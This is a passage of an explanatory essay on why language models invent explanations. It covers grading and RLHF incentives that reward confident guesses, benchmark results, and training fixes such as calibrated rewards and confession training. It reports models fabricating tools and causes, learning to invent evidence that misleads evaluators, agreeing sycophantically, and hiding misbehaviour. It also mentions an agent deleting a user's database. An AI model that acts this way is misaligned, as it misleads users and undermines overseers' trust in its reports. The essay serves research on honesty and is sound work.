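A support bot that could tell it was guessing might still guess if its training had rewarded guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training and testing do reward them. They compare a model to a student sitting an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student loses nothing by bluffing, so the best strategy is to answer every question. Students later learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but the researchers argue that models are always in "test-taking" mode. Their bound on pretraining errors explains why a model starts out producing falsehoods, and the exam argument is meant to explain why so many of them remain after later training.

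### When a guess pays

Suppose a test question asks why an upload failed, and the model has a 20% chance of naming the right cause. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance of being right were only 1%.

Deducting points for errors changes this. If a guess is right with probability p, and an error costs k points, the average score for guessing is:

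p − (1 − p) · k

Abstaining still earns 0, so guessing pays only if this number is positive. Now suppose the test's designer wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold t. The penalty should make a guess worth exactly 0 when p equals t:

t − (1 − t) · k = 0, so k = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give the formula correctly but misprint this penalty as 2.) The model with a 20% chance would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average if it guessed, so it should abstain. The table gives the average score for a guess under four rules.

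| Confidence required | Penalty for an error | 20% chance of being right | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7 | −4 | −1 |

In the earlier example with three possible causes, dropped connections accounted for half of all failed uploads. A model with this information but none about the particular upload should always blame the connection under right-or-wrong grading and never under the 75% rule.

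Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose that AI tests state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. Otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, and cautious models will do better on some tests while bolder ones do better on others. If the threshold is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds it.

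### Nine benchmarks out of ten

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks scored "I don't know" and found that nine gave no credit for it. Eight of the ten came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. A bare "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than a fabricated explanation.

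Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests do reward abstention. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about which of two people seen running from an explosion probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing.

Guessing can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and each knows the answers to 600. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 80 of them right. The guesser scores 68% with 320 wrong answers, and the cautious model scores 60% with none. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 3, the guesser would score −280 and the cautious model 600.

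### How the incentive enters training

A leaderboard can influence a model indirectly, if a company trains several versions and releases the one with the best scores. Reinforcement learning is more direct. The model attempts many problems, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

One common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, and a model writes ten answers, of which two are right, five are wrong and three are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.2, so the right answers score 0.8 above average, while the wrong answers and the abstentions both score 0.2 below it. Training therefore discourages an honest abstention as much as an error. The seven definite answers average about 0.09 above the group's mean,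 so the model earns more on average by answering than by abstaining.

If none of the ten answers is right, they all earn 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pressure to guess comes from problems that the model sometimes gets right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar distinction between kinds of test. In a multiple-choice test, guessing beats abstaining even for a model that knows nothing, because a random choice is sometimes right. In a free-form test, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but the cause of a failed upload is more like a multiple-choice question, because a few common causes cover most cases.

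This shows what right-or-wrong rewards should do. Outsiders can only infer that such rewards made the leading commercial assistants guess, because they can't inspect all the rewards those models received. Some of the rewards also weren't based on right-or-wrong grading. For example, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not finish impossible tasks.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide direct evidence from four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an error or a refusal. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three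 models did so 1% of the time or less after training.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. This time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable test problems. The training method and most of the problems were the same, so the comparison is good evidence that rewards can strongly increase or decrease abstention.

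### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

A broader test covers many reasons for abstaining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. They grouped the unanswerable questions into six kinds:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
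- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the accompanying information lacks a detail needed for the answer.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question doesn't make clear what the user wants.

The question of why an upload failed, when there is no log, is closest to underspecified context, because a log would make it answerable. The researchers made some questions of this kind by deleting the background from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question.

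AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The models declined to answer almost every time they should have on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones. All of these models are now old. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. The comparisons between related models are therefore more useful today than the scores.

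In two of those comparisons, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, two models trained to reason at length, with the ordinary assistants their developers built them from. The reasoning models abstained less even on maths and science questions, their strongest subjects, and often made up the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of maths problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

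The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. We would expect this if training rewarded a final answer regardless of what the model had worked out beforehand.

However, the 24% figure doesn't measure the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, because both reasoning models learned mainly by imitating solutions that another model had written. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a better test on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training, by testing each copy. The model first learned from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally from automatic right-or-wrong checks on maths problems and precise instructions. For most kinds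 of question, abstention improved during the first two stages. It declined in the last one, as the scoring argument predicts.

Questions with underspecified context, the ones most like a failed upload, followed a different pattern. Abstention on them fell sharply in the first stage, when the model was copying example answers and right-or-wrong grading had not yet begun. The researchers suggest that the examples contained few questions of this kind. This early drop fits the account in which a model picks up definite explanations from text.

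### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise guessing. The firm says an AI agent wrote the test's 6,000 questions, which cover six subject areas, from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for each correct answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving no points for refusals. This is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

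The firm also reports a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines it as the "proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer". Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the answer, so it can be high even for a model that makes few errors overall. Lucky guesses don't count towards it, because the test records them as correct.

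When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

By autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and Gemini 4 Argon to fewer than two.

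The spread suggests that guessing at this rate is partly a developer's choice. All three companies build highly capable models and compete on many of the same benchmarks, so neither limited ability nor leaderboard pressure forces a model to guess on half the questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had a low rate and still placed first in the firm's overall ranking in October. OpenAI published Kalai and colleagues' argument in 2025, yet its flagship had the highest rate of the four models a year later.

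Abstaining on this test also lowers a model's score less than the exam comparison implies. When an obscure fact has hundreds of possible answers, a guess rarely succeeds, so a model that declines to answer loses very little accuracy. Google may have judged that loss acceptable, or it may have trained its models on similar questions. The scores can't show which explanation is right, or whether a wrong answer was a guess or a sincere mistake, such as a false claim the model had learned from its training text.

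A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since declining every question would give it a rate of 0%. On a mid-2026 version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Tests like this one have at least become more prominent. Kalai and colleagues quoted a remark in Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". The next edition, *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), includes AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality.

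### Questions that nobody grades

All these tests have an answer key, but most questions about unobserved events don't. A developer can grade an answer about a birthday or a sum, but usually has no record of why a particular user's upload failed. A grading program is therefore unlikely to have given a model credit for guessing the cause. Right-or-wrong grading can explain fabricated causes only if the habit of guessing, learned on graded questions, carries over to ungraded ones.

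Shi and colleagues found some evidence that rewarding models for maths answers also changes how they treat questions about the world. After training only on maths, all four of their models abstained less often on 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Their abstention rates ended between 1% and 16%. When the maths training included unanswerable problems, three of the four abstained on between 70% and 99% of the factual questions, and the smallest abstained on 35%.

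The improvement may be less impressive than it looks. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so the retrained models may also have declined factual questions they could have answered.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to an unobserved event. They wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with a particular tool, such as a request for the current time in Park Forest Village, and then withheld the tool. A model failed if it invented the tool or its output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at maths, it invented tools more often.

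*The Missing "I Don't Know"* attributes this result to rewards that give nothing for abstaining. But another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that the rewards are only part of the cause. They trained two copies of the same model to use tools, with identical problems and rewards. One copy called tools directly, and the other had to reason first.

| Model | Invented a missing tool | Average reward on the training task |
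|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 0.45 |

If the reward rule alone determined how often a model fabricates, the two trained copies should have fabricated at much closer rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the factor most closely associated with the increase. Perhaps longer reasoning gives a model more chances to conclude falsely that it has a tool. The rewards could still have contributed to the gap, because the copy that reasoned also learned to earn far more of them, which suggests that training changed its behaviour more.

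Switching reasoning on can have a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, it misused that tool or invented another 36.2% of the time with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on. The model received no further training between the two tests, although its original training presumably shaped how it reasons.

These experiments make it plausible that a habit of guessing spreads beyond graded questions. But the models were mostly small, and none of the studies included questions about why a particular event had happened. A missing clock or file is also easier to notice than a missing cause.

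### Objections to the scoring argument

Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but they don't separate the two by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs, so a difference in its behaviour is hard to attribute to knowledge alone. The paper describes its work as complementing Kalai and colleagues' theory, not correcting it.

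A model cannot determine a cause it has no way to observe, so the question is why it answers instead of abstaining. Rewards for guessing may be the reason, but imitation of confident text or a weak internal signal of ignorance would produce the same reply. Tülu's early decline in abstention on underspecified questions shows that a model can lose this behavior without any right-or-wrong rewards.

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model a reason to name a cause, but no reason to leave out the word "probably". Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty. That is true of "I don't know", but a program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem will accept both "probably 12" and "12". By the same logic, "your connection probably dropped" would earn the same point as "your connection dropped".

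## Human ratings, reward models and the preference for confident answers

During post-training, developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. This might teach a model to leave out "probably", even if right-or-wrong grading doesn't, because people may prefer answers that sound sure.

### How a choice between two answers becomes a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

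The reward model reads a question x and an answer y and produces one number, R(x, y). Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual penalty for each pair of answers:

−ln σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If raters pick one answer over another 60% of the time, the average penalty is smallest when that answer's score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

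In the last step, developers usually penalise the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of this training:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β · R(x, y))

The number β sets how much the score counts compared with the penalty for drifting. Suppose a model hedges half of its explanations, and raters choose the version without the hedge 60% of the time.

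| β | Explanations without a hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

A mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in the model. Real training only approximates the formula, but Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes any behaviour more common exactly when it appears more often in the original model's high-scoring answers than in its other answers, with the highest scores counting most.

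Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains the model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

### Judging an answer without the evidence

Like the model, a rater who sees the question "Why did my upload fail at 3 p.m.?" usually has no server logs. Mason and Anand's second theorem implies that such a rater has no reason to score a true cause above an invented one, and can judge only whether a reply is clear, polite and complete. In the formula, explanations with equal scores stay in the same proportion to each other as before training, so training would affect only features that raters can see, such as hedging.

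In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried person approves it, and how the reward model scores it. They trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and to argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

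After the language model was trained with a general-purpose reward model, the evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely changed. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%. Wen and colleagues concluded from the evaluators' comments that the model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

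In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward model scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The model in training was given only the opening of each story, and GPT-4o classified between 86% and 88% of these openings as insufficient to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues call these problems major bugs that make the experiment a poor guide to ordinary training.

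But they also make it closely parallel to explaining an unobserved cause, because neither the model nor its judge had the evidence. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model could only guess, and that its invented quotations concealed this.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. When they gave the full story to both the model and its judge, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the stories from the new model's training, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. Missing evidence therefore seems to explain why the model could not learn to be right, but not why the first model became more persuasive. The researchers repeated only one of the three original set-ups and did not rerun the study with human evaluators.

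### Hedges cost points

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against doubt in four public datasets in which raters chose between texts. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Raters did not prefer emphatic certainty either, since phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

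The differences are small, and the texts also differed in other ways. People tend to hedge when they know less, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse.

A reward model trained on these collections had a much clearer bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that opened in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. If its scores follow the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged replies would correspond to raters choosing the plain version 99.7% of the time, far more lopsided than the raters' real choices.

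Leng and colleagues took responses from a standard test of reward models and added either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3), without changing the answers. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version, even when raters had rejected the response.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test on five public reward models. One was the model Zhou and colleagues had used, and the other four were at or near the top of a current leaderboard. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a sound reward model should rank answers in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec, with a direct wrong answer at the bottom.

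All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, the reverse of the intended ranking. Their accuracy at choosing the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. How they rank wrong answers matters most when a language model explains an event whose cause it can't observe, because it can name the right cause only by luck. The reward models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and outsiders can't run the same test on the private ones behind the leading assistants.

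Leng and colleagues also checked whether the bias carries over to the trained model. They asked two models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. The scores ranged widely before the training and were mostly near the top after it.

The researchers then adjusted a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school maths problems, training Llama 3 8B with the adjusted reward instead of the ordinary one lowered its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. A control model trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model was less well calibrated, so the improvement came from the reward and not the prompts. This is good evidence that a biased reward can cause overconfidence, at least in small models.

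### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on large models is that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two graphs, one from before post-training and one from after, that compare the probability the model assigned to each multiple-choice option with how often such options were right.

The same post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams but greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. A model can evidently become more truthful on one test while its probabilities become less reliable on another.

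GPT-4's post-training had several parts, and the graphs don't show which one worsened its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B to narrow this down. The original model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO also gave the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), a Llama 3.1 8B model trained in both stages had a calibration error of 25.2% on medical questions, which a later correction reduced to 5.4%.

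But post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than the originals across model sizes. Developers use different post-training methods, so the effect on calibration varies.

Most of these studies also measure probabilities inside the model, which users don't see. The studies of wording are therefore more relevant to fabricated explanations than the calibration graphs.

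### How users treat a confident explanation

A reply doesn't need to claim certainty for people to trust it. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, showed them the beginning of an AI system's reply, and had them choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. The participants relied on emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. They relied on plain statements about as often as emphatic ones. A user would probably take "Your upload failed because the server timed out" as fact, even though it doesn't mention confidence.

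Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate from a model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. The answers came from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

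A fabricated detail such as heavy afternoon traffic also makes an explanation longer, so it could increase a user's trust in the same way. It's less clear that current reward models encourage the extra length. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer ones gave lower scores to correct answers that were wordy, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an older bias towards length.

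The same experiments also provide evidence that users benefit when explanations express the model's uncertainty. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, people made more accurate estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a game in which participants learned after each of 50 questions whether they had chosen well. When the AI system hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the system gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Over the remaining 30, participants made the right choice only 86% of the time, although the system was reliable again. When the system instead hedged five right answers, participants later made the right choice 98% of the time.

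Both experiments measured how well people used expressions of doubt, not whether they liked them. Someone might dislike a hedge and still make a better decision because of it. The participants in the game also found out when their trust had been misplaced, whereas a rater comparing two explanations of a failed upload never learns whether they trusted the wrong one.

### What the question takes for granted

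The question "Why did you delete it?" assumes that something is gone, that the assistant deleted it, that there was a reason, and that the assistant can state the reason. When Jason Lemkin asked Replit's agent about his database, the first two assumptions were true. The agent could have accepted them and still questioned whether it could state the reason.

Models often accept premises even when they could check them against what they know. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) presented about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge to models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim.

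With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% of those in the most insistent form. Reasoning made the models somewhat more accurate overall but also less likely to stay neutral, so their mistakes sounded more definite.

The researchers read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article supporting the claim. A user who asks "why?" is also asking for supporting material, though less forcefully, and a model may invent a cause for the same reason it invents a citation.

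A similar problem occurs with real questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared 500 sound questions from Reddit with 500 that rested on a false premise, and found that models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether the premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others.

Preference training may contribute to fabricated explanations by rewarding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues include agreement with beliefs that a question only implies, such as a "why" question about experts lying about climate change. In their experiments, users stated their beliefs more explicitly, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then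 scored them all with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

A model then wrote several replies to each question, and the one the reward model scored highest was kept. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The same method can therefore encourage or discourage sycophancy, depending on what the reward model has learned from human raters.

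Fein and colleagues found sycophancy in their reward models too. They used only questions that each reward model could judge correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

However, a model that distrusted every premise would be worse. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and judged that only about 13 had a false premise. They found that methods for catching false premises usually also rejected many true ones. On a set of cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash without extra documents correctly rejected 93% of the false premises but accepted only 33% of the true ones. When they weighted their results to match the 13% rate of false premises, simply answering the question worked best.

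Someone who asks why an upload failed is nearly always right that it failed, and an assistant that began by disputing this would be irritating and usually wrong. The question also assumes that the assistant can know the cause. That assumption is more doubtful, and none of these studies tests it.

### From a liking for confidence to an invented cause

Researchers have shown that public reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and that training with such a reward can make small models overconfident. But the experiments mostly compare a direct and a hedged version of the same answer, whereas a fabricated explanation also contains a cause that the model had no basis for naming. It is still an inference that raters prefer such an explanation to an honest admission that the cause is unknown, and that such preferences explain what commercial assistants do.

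That inference could fail because raters might like a reply that lists the likely causes and what to check, though they would probably prefer a definite cause to a bare "I don't know". Even without logs, they can see that such a reply is polite, useful and complete.

Preference training may also make models more willing to abstain. Tülu 3 became more willing to do so on most kinds of unanswerable question during this stage. Deceptive replies also fell from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, but this is weaker evidence because gpt-5-thinking's training directly rewarded admitting failure, which ordinary human ratings may not do.

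A direct test would use questions about failed uploads whose cause can't be determined from the logs. Each rater would compare a reply that gives one cause with one that states the cause is unknown and suggests a check. Half the raters would see the logs and know that the model had seen nothing more. The other half would see only the question and the two replies.

If only the raters without logs favoured the invented cause, the problem would be missing information, and developers could fix it by showing raters the model's evidence. If both groups favoured it, even raters who knew that nothing supported it would be choosing a definite answer, and more information would not be enough. The researchers could then fit a reward model to each group's choices and train a copy of the same assistant with each one, to test whether the raters' preference affects what the assistant tells users.

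## Training and system design that reduce invented explanations

If right-or-wrong grading and human ratings teach models to sound sure, developers can change what they reward. They can also change the system around a model, for example by changing which records it can read or what form its answers must take. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with small models. Many of the methods reduce unsupported claims, but they often remove some correct or useful answers too.

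### Scoring the stated confidence

The penalty rule described earlier discourages unlikely guesses, but it leaves a model only two options, to answer or to say nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a third. Their model states a confidence with each answer, and the reward depends on both:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

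Suppose a model's best guess about a failed upload has a 30% chance of being right. If it says "30%", it earns 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, which averages 0.09. If it claims certainty, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages −0.4. For any chance p of being right, the average works out as:

average R = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so stating confidence honestly gets the highest score. The remaining term, p², is largest for the most likely answer, so the scoring also rewards choosing the best available guess.

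Without the first c in the reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. Squared error matters too. With the logarithmic penalty that forecasters also use, the honest 30% guess would average about −0.31, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0.

This reward favours guessing with a stated confidence over answering "I don't know", which counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence and earns 0. A guess with an honest confidence estimate earns more than 0 on average, however unlikely it is to be right. In the earlier example with three causes, "a dropped connection, 50% likely" would average 0.25. That reply is useful if the product displays the percentage, but without it the user can't tell how likely the guess is to be right.

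Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each depended on two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one, or neither of the relevant two. On questions of this type, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a copy trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The two models were about equally accurate, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

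On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.21. That was less than half the other copy's 0.46, but still too large for a user to take a stated confidence of 70% literally. Telling the other copy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its gap on the original task from 0.37 to 0.34.

One variant did lose accuracy. Before training on maths, it was trained to imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty. It was better calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the version without this imitation stage, but it answered only 43.8% of them correctly, compared with 50.9% for the other version. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its knowledge.

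### Making silence better than an error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores abstentions separately from right and wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1, which is the penalty rule with a confidence threshold of 50%.

In the earlier example, two of the ten answers to one problem are right, five are wrong and three are "I don't know". The average reward is now −0.3. The abstentions score 0.3 above it and the errors 0.7 below, so training no longer treats abstentions and errors alike. If seven answers were right and three were abstentions, the average would be 0.7 and the abstentions would score 0.7 below it. The same rule therefore also pushes a model to answer the questions it can usually get right.

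The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the context.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 points for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 points for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-level reward halved the errors and lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Giving the model half a point for abstaining was a worse tradeoff. It removed another 3.6 percentage points of wrong answers but also 6.1 of right ones, so the extra abstentions replaced right answers more often than wrong ones.

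Needless abstention can be far more severe. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate "I don't know" answers on questions it failed in all 256 attempts. On school maths problems, the resulting model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

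A failed upload has only a few common causes, so the most similar test in the study used questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger. The three-level reward lowered errors on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, while R-Tuning raised them slightly.

But this reward would not reliably stop a model from fabricating causes, because it depends on whether the stated cause is true, and a fabricated explanation can be true. Suppose dropped connections cause 60% of failed uploads. A model with no log that always blames the connection would earn 0.2 points on average, more than it would get for abstaining, so training would teach it to do that. Under the confidence-scored reward, the model would name the same cause but would have to state that it was only 60% likely.

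### Confessing afterwards

In December 2025, OpenAI described another approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request as usual, then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The training scored this confession only for honesty, and the confession could not change the reward for the original answer. A model that had bluffed to earn a high reward could therefore admit it without losing that reward.

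In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of its faults that it failed to confess was higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The training brought only a modest improvement, since the model already confessed to many of its faults when asked.

A confession also leaves the fabricated answer in place, so it helps only if someone reads the confession or the system acts on it. A model also can't confess to a fault that it doesn't recognise. o3 could have confessed that it had no tool for running code, because this was a plain fact about its situation. But a model that has mistaken a general pattern for a finding about one user's upload may sincerely report that it did nothing wrong.

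### Training a model to decide when a case is closed

A reward can also depend on whether the evidence justifies naming a cause. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses official investigations for such a reward, because investigators often conclude that they cannot determine the cause, and in those cases the right answer is to leave the question open.

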